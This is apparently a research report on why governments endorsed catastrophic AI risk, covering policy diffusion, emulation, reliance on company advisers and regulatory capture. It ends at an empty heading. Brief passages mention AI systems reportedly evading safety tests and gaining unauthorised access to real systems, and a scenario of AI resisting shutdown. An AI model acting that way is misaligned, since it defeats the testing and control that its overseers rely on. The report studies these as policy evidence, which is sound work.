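# Why governments endorsed catastrophic AI risk: independent assessment, imitation and the influence of advisers

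## What have governments said about catastrophic AI risk, and why does it matter how they came to say it?

Since 2023, governments on every inhabited continent have endorsed official texts about the dangers of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some have also founded public bodies to test AI models or passed laws that cover them. They may have taken these steps because they studied the danger themselves, copied one another, treated signing as routine diplomacy, or accepted what a few companies and advisers told them.

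In March 2023 the UK government published a white paper (a statement of planned policy) called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It mentioned existential risk from AI only briefly, in a box about a proposed risk-monitoring function, as an example of a "high impact but low probability" risk. That November the same government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park and published the resulting agreement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In it, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". That was a fast shift in emphasis for one government, and it is not obvious that all 28 could have looked into the question themselves in those eight months.

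### Terms

*Frontier AI* is the British government's term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, defines them as models that can handle a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced ones. The systems this definition covers therefore change over time. In October 2023 they included OpenAI's GPT-4, and the governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration had not seen the models the term covers in late 2026.

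A *catastrophic risk* is the possibility of harm on a very large scale. An *existential risk* is the extreme case, human extinction or a permanent collapse. If terrorists used AI to make a pathogen that killed a million people, that would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity would survive it. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, submitted to the British Parliament, the philosopher Toby Ord emphasized that a country could not recover from even one existential disaster. Ord estimated the chance of such a disaster over the next century at one in six, counting all causes, including pandemics and AI with the wrong goals. The Bletchley text contains the word "catastrophic" but not "existential" or "extinction".

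A *summit declaration* is a joint text that delegations agree on at an international meeting. It sets out shared views and intentions but, unlike a treaty, creates no legal duties. Governments conduct some of their AI diplomacy through the G7, whose members are the United States, Canada, France, Japan, Italy, Britain and Germany. The EU also takes part. The group has no formal powers and exists mainly to coordinate policy and exchange views, according to the Danish newspaper B.T. (*G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*, 2026).

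An *AI safety institute* is a state-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain founded the first in 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. A minister told the UK Parliament that the institute would build the public sector's own capacity for testing and research. In this report, *endorsement* means any official act by which a government says it takes catastrophic AI risk seriously, from a signature to a costly measure.

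### From 2021 to November 2026

The UK government had already raised the subject in its *National AI Strategy* of 2021, in which ministers said they took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities and goals its makers did not intend. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, traces what followed. Around the time of the March 2023 white paper, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of Google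 DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed it, and met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, the same month. Sunak announced the summit in June, and the declaration and the new institute followed in November. At a second summit, in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised safety frameworks for their own models. The EU's AI Act took effect that August, with a category for models that might pose systemic risk. In June 2026 the G7 leaders promised closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. In September the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint text by leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission. On 9 November nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which names loss of control among the risks. On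 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the world was nearing a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham will put the matter at the top of the agenda when Britain presides over the G20, a larger group of major economies, in 2027.

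### Four grades of endorsement

These acts differ a good deal in what they cost and in how much anyone had to find out first.

Signing a joint text is the easiest form of endorsement, because a government can quickly join a finished statement without studying the risk itself. The September 2026 call, for example, had the backing of 22 leaders from 20 countries at launch, according to the Finnish-language announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, and the text remained open to more.

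A leader's speech commits only one government, but the leader has at least agreed to the words. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given on 26 October, Sunak said he was "unashamedly optimistic" about technology before turning to its dangers. According to the Jersey Evening Post's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023), he supported his warning about the gravest dangers by quoting that May's extinction statement, which he credited to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts". The speech is good evidence that Sunak wanted to speak on the subject, but much weaker evidence that anyone in government had checked the experts' claims. Speeches also don't always lead to policy. Boris Johnson, as Ritchie and colleagues recount, asked the UN General Assembly in 2019 whether AI would bring "pink-eyed terminators", and no policy followed at the time.

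Between April and September 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science did its own assessment, reviewing the literature and consulting more than 50 experts. Its staff concluded that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI. They added that many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely, since a system would have to outpace countermeasures, gain control of critical systems and stop people from switching it off. The paper is labelled "Not a statement of government policy", and the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, has a similar disclaimer. It is a little odd that the government published its officials' work without adopting it, and that those officials were more guarded than the prime minister was in the same month.

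The last grade is a measure that makes a government give up money or freedom of action, or makes somebody else do so. Britain committed £100 million to its institute, far more than the EU or the United States gave theirs, according to Ritchie and colleagues. But ministers first announced the money for a taskforce meant to secure national capability and spread the use of AI models, and only later turned the taskforce towards safety. The £500 million in Burnham's 2026 Budget is also hard to interpret, because it covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as frontier AI testing, and the Prime Minister's Office gave no breakdown.

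A government's motive can also be unclear when its action causes heavy losses. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration barred all non-Americans from two Anthropic models. The administration cited an unspecified national security concern, and Anthropic had to suspend the models for every customer. An official might have given that order out of fear of a catastrophe or to keep an American advantage at home.

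The four grades are evidence of different things, so a higher grade isn't necessarily better evidence than a lower one. Spending suggests that a government means what it says, while an assessment suggests that someone has examined the risk. A government can spend heavily because of a belief it adopted from others, and it can study a risk carefully and then do nothing about it.

### Rival explanations

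Political scientists call it *policy diffusion* when one government's choice makes another government more or less likely to choose the same thing. Some of the possible explanations for the endorsements are forms of diffusion, while others would hold even if no government paid attention to any other.

- *Own assessment*: officials examined the evidence themselves and concluded that the risk was serious.
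- *Learning from others*: evidence from elsewhere, such as another state's test results, changed what a government believed.
- *Emulation*: a government copied others to look modern or responsible, whatever the evidence.
- *Competition*: a government took up the subject to win investment, influence or standing before a rival did, as when Sunak said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation".
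- *Pressure*: a stronger state, or a body on which the government depended, made it expensive to refuse.
- *Diplomacy*: delegates signed because the wording was mild enough for everyone and a refusal would have embarrassed the host.
- *Reliance on companies and advisers*: officials adopted the judgment of people they trusted in place of examining the question, a habit that political scientists call *cue-taking*.
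- *Common shock*: an event such as the release of ChatGPT moved many governments at once, so that they acted alike without influencing one another.

Several of these explanations can apply to the same government at once. In the September 2026 call, the leaders gave two grounds for concern. The first was that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, which is evidence or a shock. The second was that "leading scientists and executives" were warning about the pace of development, which is a cue. B.T. reported that the G7 leaders who promised in June to cooperate on risk also discussed how countries outside the United States might get access to advanced American models. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were on the guest list for that day's working lunch.

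Burnham's warning of 30 November is similarly mixed. It drew on a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent the day before and on calls with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Burnham read out a passage, reproduced in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), in which the institute's staff said they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI abilities could advance faster than the ability to control them. The government appears to have consulted its own experts and then the companies, but those experts also depend on the companies for access to models. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute. It is hard to say how far an assessment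 is a government's own when the firm being assessed decides what the assessors may see.

### What "dozens of governments agree" is worth

People immediately began to cite the endorsements as evidence. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that major nations had "all agreed" on a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity, although the sentence they agreed to does not include the words "to humanity". Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023) said the declaration showed an "international consensus" that frontier systems pose significant risks, with the potential for catastrophic harm if developers and governments neglect safety.

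At least 40 countries have endorsed at least one of the Bletchley text (which New Zealand joined in 2024), the September 2026 call and the Paris Declaration, so "dozens" is accurate as a count. It is less clear what exactly the 40 agree on, because only the Bletchley text contains the word "catastrophic".

How much evidence the number of endorsements adds depends on their *independence*. Two judgments are independent, given the facts, if knowing one does not help predict the other. Suppose twenty finance ministries publish the same growth forecast. If each built its own model, their agreement is good evidence for the forecast. But if they all copied the International Monetary Fund's figure, there is only one forecast, and its quality depends on the Fund's model. Similarly, if most of the 40 endorsements go back to a few warnings from the spring of 2023, someone who has already read those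 warnings learns little more about the risk from the signatures, though perhaps a good deal about politics.

The same expert opinion may also be counted twice. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed a research programme on AI at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had signed the open letter of March 2023, and Sunak had based his point about extinction on the experts' statement that May. When researchers cite the governments' agreement as evidence that the concern is sound, they may be partly citing their own field's opinion. This need not involve dishonesty, since it happens wherever officials listen to specialists and the specialists are encouraged by being heard.

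Even if governments copied one another or relied on advisers, that would not show that the risk is unreal. The Government Office for Science warned in its 2023 paper that AI companies have incentives to keep up interest in their technology, and that these very probably colour what industry figures say in public and in private. That is a reason to give an executive's warning less weight, but not to believe the opposite, since a company that profits from talk of powerful machines may also be building them. Relying on experts can also be sensible, as it is when governments do so about vaccines and bridges. The British AI minister Kanishka Narayan, quoted by the House of Lords Library, said that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts", and his remark is as reliable a guide to the danger as those experts are. A reader who learns that a government signed a statement on the strength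 of others' judgment should therefore stop counting that signature as extra evidence and return to their earlier view of the risk, without lowering it further.

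## How do policies and ideas spread from one government to another?

To show that one government influenced another, researchers have to start by assuming that each decided independently, then find evidence against that assumption. *Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett 2006), the opening article of a journal issue on the worldwide spread of free markets and democracy, takes independent decisions as its null hypothesis. A country that sells its state railway, for example, may be reacting only to its own debts, parties and voters. The article uses the term "diffusion" only when other countries' earlier choices systematically affect such decisions. The survey chapter *Transnational diffusion* reports a consensus that diffusion results from interdependence.

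Researchers often first notice diffusion as an S-shaped curve in which a few governments adopt a policy, then many adopt it quickly, then the last few follow. Privatisation, open capital markets and democracy all followed such a curve in the 1980s and 1990s, when the share of countries that were democracies rose from under 30% to almost 60%. The curve is weak evidence that governments influenced one another, because it would also appear if each government reacted independently to the same event and most took a moderate amount of time to do so.

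### Four mechanisms

The standard mechanisms are learning, competition, coercion (called pressure in the list of rival explanations above) and emulation.

In learning, officials change their beliefs in response to what happens in other countries. Simmons and colleagues describe the ideal version as Bayesian updating, in which an official starts with a rough probability for each of several hypotheses and adjusts it as results come in from abroad. The official may still reach a false conclusion. If each government watches a few leading governments and sets aside what it knows privately, they can all make the same mistake. Suppose nine countries have signed a declaration, and a tenth has an unpublished report from its own analysts that doubts the premise. The tenth signs anyway because it assumes that nine governments can't all have been careless. An eleventh country then sees ten signatures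 but doesn't know about the report.

Learning from another government also requires evidence. When a city bans smoking in restaurants, its neighbours can later check whether the restaurants lost business. A government that says AI could cause a catastrophe produces no such result, although it may publish tests of AI models that others can learn from.

Under competition, a government adopts a policy because it would otherwise lose out to rivals that already have, whether or not its own beliefs have changed. Elkins, Guzman and Simmons, in the same journal issue, studied treaties that protect foreign investors and found that developing countries were much more likely to sign one once their main rivals for trade and investment had done so. Competition requires something tangible at stake, such as investment or exports, so it could more easily explain why a government bids to host an AI summit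 than why it sincerely believes in a risk of catastrophe.

To establish coercion, Simmons and colleagues require the identity of whoever applied the pressure, evidence that this actor favoured the policy, and a channel through which the pressure reached the weaker government, such as dependence on loans from the International Monetary Fund. They also allow for softer forms of coercion, in which a powerful country may move first, so that its rule becomes the obvious one for everyone to coordinate on, or its experts may set the terms in which others discuss a subject.

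Emulation, or imitation, is harder to detect, because governments that copy for appearance's sake seldom admit it. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) explain that a government that emulates focuses on the other government, while one that learns focuses on the policy. For example, a child who avoids a hot stove after seeing someone touch it has learned, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating. They add that saying cities learn or imitate is shorthand for what mayors, council members and officials do.

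### Copying to look legitimate

In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000) ask why organisations in the same field grow so alike even while the people running them are trying to change them. They call the process *institutional isomorphism* and divide it into three kinds. *Coercive isomorphism* comes from the law and from bodies that an organisation depends on. *Mimetic isomorphism* is copying under uncertainty. When goals are vague and nobody knows what works, following a respected peer takes little effort and is easy to defend. *Normative isomorphism* comes through the professions, as people with the same training and contacts take the same ideas of good practice from one employer to the next.

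Normative isomorphism doesn't fit neatly among the four diffusion mechanisms. If two ministries hire advisers from the same university programme, they may arrive at the same view without either paying attention to the other. Their judgments still aren't independent, because both come from the same training. A researcher who found no copying between the ministries could easily count them as two independent opinions. Political scientists study a related route through epistemic communities, which are networks of experts whom governments consult.

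John Meyer and colleagues applied this kind of argument to whole states. In *World Society and the Nation-State* (1997), they argued that there is a worldwide model of what a proper state looks like, and that governments adopt it more or less regardless of local need. They predicted that if an unknown society were discovered on a remote island, it would soon have a government with the usual ministries and agencies. Meyer's group had earlier found that mass schooling expanded in all countries between 1950 and 1970, whatever their ideology, political system or wealth.

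A structure that an organisation adopts for legitimacy may get in the way of its work. *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony*, an earlier paper by Meyer and Brian Rowan, argues that organisations cope by leaving a gap between the formal structure and what people do each day. For example, Strang and Chang, whose work Simmons and colleagues summarise, found that many countries ratified International Labour Organization treaties on welfare rights, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. Simmons and colleagues are reluctant to call this bad faith, since a government may accept a new norm before it can afford to act on it. An AI declaration with no budget behind it could likewise reflect either bad faith or a norm that the government accepts but cannot yet afford to act on.

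*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the spread of a norm into three stages. First, campaigners persuade a few governments to accept it. The tipping point comes once roughly a third of states have accepted the norm, including some whose support is essential. This starts a *norm cascade*, in which other governments join largely for their reputation and because their peers have joined. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. In the paper's example, about 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

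About 40 countries, or roughly a fifth of the United Nations' members, have endorsed at least one of the main texts on AI risk. That is below the rough threshold for a tipping point, although the threshold is a generalisation from a few cases and the United States and China were among the first to sign. If a cascade comes, later signatures will be weaker evidence than early ones of what the signatories believe.

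### Learning by shortcut

Officials may sincerely want a policy that works and still search for one badly. Kurt Weyland described this in *Bounded Rationality and Policy Diffusion* (2007), a study of pension and health reform in Latin America. Chile privatised its pensions in 1981, and several governments in the region later followed. Weyland explained their choices by mental shortcuts that psychologists had found in individuals. Officials focused on a vivid example close by (the *availability* heuristic) and read too much into Chile's early good results (*representativeness*). They also stayed close to the Chilean design even where it didn't suit their own circumstances (*anchoring*).

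Lee and Strang found a similar bias in rich countries that cut public employment in the 1980s and 1990s. Governments responded to evidence that the cuts had helped an economy, which agreed with what most economists already thought, but heavily discounted evidence that a larger public sector was good for growth. Simmons and colleagues concede that learning and emulation overlap in such cases. Officials learn in this partial way when they read one striking report of an AI model evading a safety test but never see the tests in which nothing happened, or when they remember only the predictions of disaster that failed.

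### How researchers measure diffusion

The usual tool is *event-history analysis*, which estimates the chance that a government adopts a policy in a given year if it has not already done so. A simple version looks like this:

log[ hᵢ(t) / (1 − hᵢ(t)) ] = a(t) + b·xᵢ(t) + c·Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t−1)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that government i adopts in year t, given that it hasn't yet, and hᵢ(t) is the corresponding probability. The term a(t) is a separate constant for each year, which captures whatever affects all governments equally in that year. The government's own traits, such as its wealth, size or number of technical staff, are in xᵢ(t), and b measures their effects. The sum runs over every other government j, with yⱼ(t−1) equal to 1 if j had adopted by the end of the previous year and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢⱼ is the researcher's assumption about how much j matters to i, based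 perhaps on distance, trade or a shared language. The coefficient c measures how closely a government's adoption is associated with earlier adoptions by the governments that matter to it.

Suppose a government has two relevant neighbours, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and only the one with the larger weight has adopted. The sum is then 0.7, so if c is 1.5, the log-odds rise by 1.05, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. A government that had a 5% chance of adopting that year would then have a chance of about 13%.

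A researcher can use the model to test different mechanisms by choosing different weights. Shipan and Volden did this for the 675 American cities that had at least 50,000 inhabitants in 2000. They recorded when, between 1975 and 2000, each city first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants and young people's access to tobacco. A city contributed one observation per year for each policy until it adopted that policy. This produced 34,415 observations, of which about 1.5% were adoptions. The table gives the results from testing each mechanism separately.

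| Mechanism | What Shipan and Volden measured | Change in a city's odds of adopting |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population already living under other cities' rules | 49% higher for each extra 10 percentage points |
| Competition | Population of nearby cities without the rule, relative to the city's own | 33% lower for a rise of one standard deviation |
| Imitation | Whether the nearest larger city in the state had adopted | About three times as high |
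| Coercion | Whether the state had its own law on the subject | 26% lower |
| Coercion | Whether state law barred or limited local rules | 94% lower |

The estimated effect of imitation shrank when all four mechanisms were included in one model. Its coefficient fell by more than half, to 0.456, which corresponds to odds about 58% higher. Measuring imitation alone would have exaggerated its effect, because much of what had looked like copying a big neighbour was apparently learning from cities across the state.

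The effect of imitation also faded with time. When Shipan and Volden reran the model with other cities' choices lagged by two years, the coefficient for imitation nearly halved, while those for learning and competition each fell by less than a quarter. Their theory predicts this, because a city council that wants to resemble a leader will do so promptly or turn to something else, whereas evidence about a policy stays useful. Imitation was also weaker in larger cities. A larger neighbour's adoption raised the odds of adoption by 59% in a city of 50,000 people and by 34% in a city of 500,000, and the effect disappeared at about 1.2 million. Big cities have larger and more professional governments, which may make them better at judging a policy for themselves. Countries may not behave the same way, but small states with few AI specialists are an obvious place to look for imitation.

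Two of the measures would not transfer well to AI. The measure of learning captures only the opportunity to learn. Shipan and Volden defend it by arguing that antismoking rules turned out well and cities rarely repealed them, and they accept that without such evidence it would be harder to say what cities had learned. Warnings about a future catastrophe have no comparable record. The measure of coercion covers state governments stopping cities from acting, which is nearly the opposite of a powerful country pressing a weaker one to sign.

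### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs among some 350 peoples, and Francis Galton asked how many of the cases were independent. If several peoples had taken a custom from the same source, Tylor had counted one case several times. Scholars call this *Galton's problem*, and it affects the coefficient c in the model above. A positive c means that governments tend to adopt a policy after the governments the researcher has linked them to. Influence would produce this pattern, but at least two other things could also produce it.

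One is a common shock, an event that affects several governments at once. The yearly constants remove a shock only if it affects every government equally, and the release of ChatGPT may well have alarmed ministers more in English-speaking countries with large technology industries. A researcher would probably also give those countries heavy weights for one another. Suppose five of them each ordered a review in early 2023 without consulting the rest, and the reviews took between six and eighteen months. Governments with longer reviews would act after those with shorter ones, so the estimate of c could be positive even though none had copied another.

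Similar states may also act alike without any shock. Researchers often base the weights on similarity, such as a common language or comparable income, and similar countries tend to have similar problems, parties and civil services. If the model leaves out one of those traits, c absorbs its effect. Shipan and Volden included seven characteristics of each city, several more of its state, and a constant for each year. These controls are a reasonable defence, especially with tens of thousands of observations, but they can't cover every relevant trait.

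The AI endorsements provide far less data for statistical analysis. Twenty-eight countries agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at the same summit, so most of them had no earlier signatory to include in the sum. The other texts add only about a dozen countries over about three years. A regression on so little data could not separate the mechanisms, so researchers have to rely more on documents, including their wording.

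There is some precedent for studying language as evidence of influence between governments. *Policy Diffusion*, a study of American smoking restrictions, found that the spread of restrictions among the states linked to a given state predicted some of the ways people there framed the issue. The study did not test whether one state borrowed another's phrases.

### Pressure on the record: money laundering

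There is unusually clear evidence that pressure helped spread rules against money laundering. The United States made money laundering a federal crime in 1986, and three years later the G7 created the Financial Action Task Force. The task force issued forty recommendations in 1990 and, in June 2000, published a list of 15 countries and territories that it considered uncooperative. Being listed gave foreign banks a reason to avoid a country, which was a serious threat to small financial centres. More than 170 countries eventually adopted the standard rules, including poor states for which they were expensive and of little obvious use.

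The political scientist Jason Sharman argued in *The Money Laundry* (2011) and earlier work that governments adopted anti-money-laundering rules despite little evidence that the rules reduced crime. Blacklisting partly explains this, but some governments also adopted the rules because respectable states were expected to have them, or because they feared that investors would compare them unfavourably with their neighbours. Other scholars give more weight to governments learning from experience abroad.

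The evidence of coercion meets all three conditions set by Simmons and colleagues, because the Task Force was a known actor, had published its preferences and could use its list to enforce them. The 170 adoptions are therefore not 170 separate findings that the rules work.

### What each mechanism predicts

The entries below on timing and on who copies whom draw mainly on Simmons and colleagues and on Shipan and Volden. The others are inferences from how each mechanism works. Local adaptation is probably the least reliable sign. Beckert (2010) argues that the same processes that make institutions alike can also drive them apart, so a government that merely emulates may not produce a close copy. The last row shows a common shock with no diffusion, for comparison.

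| Mechanism | Timing | Who copies whom | Wording | Local adaptation | If the leader changes course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | After results are available, with a lasting effect | Any government may follow one with informative results | Cites evidence, largely in its own words | Considerable, but less when officials rely on shortcuts | Followers reconsider if the change reveals new evidence |
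| Competition | After a rival gains an advantage, and for as long as the rivalry lasts | Rivals of similar standing follow each other | Stresses investment, jobs or national leadership | Enough to match or outdo the rival | Followers change too if the advantage disappears |
| Coercion | After a threat, a condition or a deadline | Weaker governments follow stronger ones or the bodies these influence | Close to the text that the stronger side wants | Little on paper, though enforcement may be weak | Followers relax once the pressure stops |
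| Emulation | Soon after a prominent government adopts, then fading | Smaller governments follow leaders, or peers with whom they identify | Borrowed phrases and appeals to international standards | Little in form, though practice may differ | Followers drop the policy if they were copying that leader, but may keep it if it has become a general norm |
| Common shock | Soon after the event, at a pace set at home | Nobody copies anybody | Mentions the same event in different words | Varies with domestic conditions | No response |

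## Why would officials rely on companies and outside advisers, and how strong is the evidence that they did?

A minister can come to believe that a risk is serious by adopting a trusted person's judgment, whatever other governments do. Political scientists call this cue-taking and have mostly studied it in the US Congress, where members have to vote on far more than they can read. The House of Representatives, for example, held 1,187 recorded votes in 1997 and 1998.

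### How legislators take cues

In 1969 the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed a stratified random sample of House members about particular votes that were coming up or had just taken place, to reconstruct each decision step by step (archive entry, *Congressmen's Voting Decisions, 1969*, 2014). His resulting book, *Congressmen's Voting Decisions*, weighs the influence of constituents, colleagues, party leaders, interest groups and the administration. Kingdon noticed that many members waited to vote until certain colleagues had voted. Donald Matthews and James Stimson, who also interviewed House members, concluded in *Yeas and Nays* (1975) that a member facing an unfamiliar bill usually follows a trusted colleague who knows the subject. In a later example from a Senate aide, Republicans voting on farm bills would come into the chamber and ask, "How did Conrad vote?", because Conrad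 Burns was their expert on agriculture.

Interviews can't rule out the possibility that members vote alike simply because they think alike. Fong (2020), in *Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress*, addressed this by studying committee seats that opened mid-session because a member had died, resigned or moved. Parties fill the other 95% or so of open seats at the start of a Congress, when an election has often changed the agenda as well. A member who joins a committee mid-session soon learns its subject, while the member's allies have the same voters and opinions as before. Colleagues who had often cosponsored the new committee member's bills began to vote with that member more often, specifically on the committee's subjects. Fong estimated that cue-taking accounted for between 5.4% and 31.5% of all voting decisions from 1979 to 2015, and some of it crossed party lines.

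In *Examining Legislative Cue-Taking in the US Senate*, Box-Steffensmeier, Ryan and Sokhey (2015) used television footage to time 16 Senate votes and found that committee leaders and senior senators generally voted early. That fits the theory of cue-taking, although a senator may vote early for other reasons. Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues also point out that members do more of their own research when a vote is prominent.

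These studies show that busy politicians rely on fellow legislators who know more than they do. Those legislators also had to face voters, so the studies don't show that politicians rely on companies. Officials dealing with AI in 2023 had fewer experts to choose from, because a handful of firms employed most of the people who had built the most capable models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, cites this kind of knowledge gap as one reason regulators find it hard not to defer to the firms they oversee.

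### When to believe a biased adviser

Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argue in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998) that to believe a speaker, a listener must think the speaker knows something useful and wants similar outcomes. If their interests differ, the listener needs another reason to trust the speaker, such as a penalty for lying, a real chance that somebody will check, or a sacrifice that the speaker would make only for a message that mattered. These conditions depend on what the listener perceives, so an official can easily be persuaded by someone who doesn't deserve to be trusted.

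An AI executive knows a lot about the company's own models but may not know whether later models could cause a catastrophe. The executive and the official may also want different things. The executive faces little penalty for a mistaken warning, because nobody in 2023 could disprove a claim about 2035.

The value of a warning depends on how likely the speaker was to give it anyway. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a risk is serious. An adviser who gains from alarm would warn with probability 0.9 if the risk were serious and 0.6 if it were not. After hearing the warning, the official should believe that the risk is serious with probability

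(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14%.

An adviser who loses by warning speaks up less often in both cases, with probability 0.5 if the risk is serious and 0.1 if it isn't. The same calculation then gives about 36%. All these numbers are invented. The last row of the table is for an official who can't tell which kind of adviser is speaking and thinks the two kinds are equally likely.

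| Adviser | Chance of a warning if the risk is serious | Chance of a warning if it is not | Official's belief after a warning | Official's belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains by warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% | 3% |
| Loses by warning | 0.5 | 0.1 | 36% | 6% |
| Could be either | 0.7 | 0.35 | 18% | 5% |

Even the self-interested adviser's warning is some evidence of the risk, because this adviser is still more likely to give it when the risk is real. If the adviser were equally likely to warn whether or not the risk was real, the official's estimate should stay at 10%.

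In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a biased expert can communicate. In a simple version of their model, the seriousness of a risk is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The official wants to set the level of precaution equal to the seriousness. The company knows the true value but always wants a level 0.1 higher. It faces no penalty for misreporting, and the official knows about its bias. The company can't credibly report an exact figure, because the official would adjust it downward and the company, expecting this, would inflate it further.

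The company can credibly convey only whether the value is above or below 0.3. The official responds to "low" with a precaution level of 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the true value is exactly 0.3, the company wants a level of 0.4, which is halfway between those responses, so it has no preference between the two messages. It prefers to say "high" when the value is above 0.3 and "low" when it is below. If the company wants a level at least 0.25 higher than the official does, its messages carry no information. By this logic, an official might learn from an AI company that a risk deserves attention but should be wary of the company's precise estimate of it.

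### Communities of experts, and lobbyists who help their friends

Governments also consult epistemic communities, which Peter Haas defined in 1992 as networks of experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of proof and a policy aim. Haas had earlier found that Mediterranean governments did more about marine pollution where ecologists had gained influence inside the administration. Unlike members of an ordinary interest group, members of an epistemic community should withdraw from the debate if evidence undermines their beliefs about causes. Whether they would do so is hard to check when those beliefs concern machines nobody has built yet. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues applied the term to AI safety researchers in *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* (2023).

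In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, rather than trying to change minds. They supply research, political intelligence and labour, so these legislators can do more than their own staff could manage. If a donor pays for an AI specialist in the office of a senator who already wants an AI law, the senator may produce a better bill, or produce it sooner, without changing their views. A researcher who saw only the specialist and the bill could easily mistake this for persuasion.

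### Did the warnings serve the companies?

*Regulatory capture* means that an industry comes to control the rules meant to regulate it. The economist George Stigler wrote that, "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". AI technology changes fast, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which quotes Stigler, says that capture is especially likely under these conditions.

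Critics have suggested several ways that warnings of catastrophe might help AI companies. The warnings could draw attention away from harms that existing products cause, such as bias and privacy violations, and could lead to licences that only large companies can afford. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, made both arguments in 2023, the year OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to license developers of advanced AI. Companies may also warn of a danger and then offer to manage it themselves, hoping that voluntary rules will replace binding ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes companies asking the US government for regulatory relief in exchange for voluntary cooperation. Anthropic, for example, asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment. But Anthropic and OpenAI also proposed that federal agencies learn to assess powerful models quickly,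 which is hard to explain if the companies only wanted to avoid oversight.

The companies' lobbying counts against the argument that they wanted licences as a barrier to rivals, because a company with that aim would be unlikely to try to weaken the rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) report in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that industry fought the regulation of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Their interviewees described attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold so that the strictest rules would cover fewer models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". But a company that hoped to replace binding rules with voluntary ones would be expected to lobby this way, so the lobbying doesn't rebut that version of the capture argument. Wei and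 colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

Scientists also gave similar warnings before there were any AI companies to profit from them. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that pursue a purpose their makers did not intend. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In a February 2015 blog post, months before co-founding OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

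So the companies did not invent the fear, though they may have had reasons to spread it in 2023. The scientists aren't a wholly separate source either, because some company founders took the idea from earlier writers and many university researchers depend on companies for money or computing power. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the extinction statement of May 2023, had left Google that month to speak freely. This made his warning a little more like that of an adviser who loses by speaking, though he was 75 and could presumably afford to leave. The bottom row of the table seems about right for most company warnings. The companies had conflicting interests, and an official could not easily tell which of them lay behind a warning.

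### What officials and experts told interviewers

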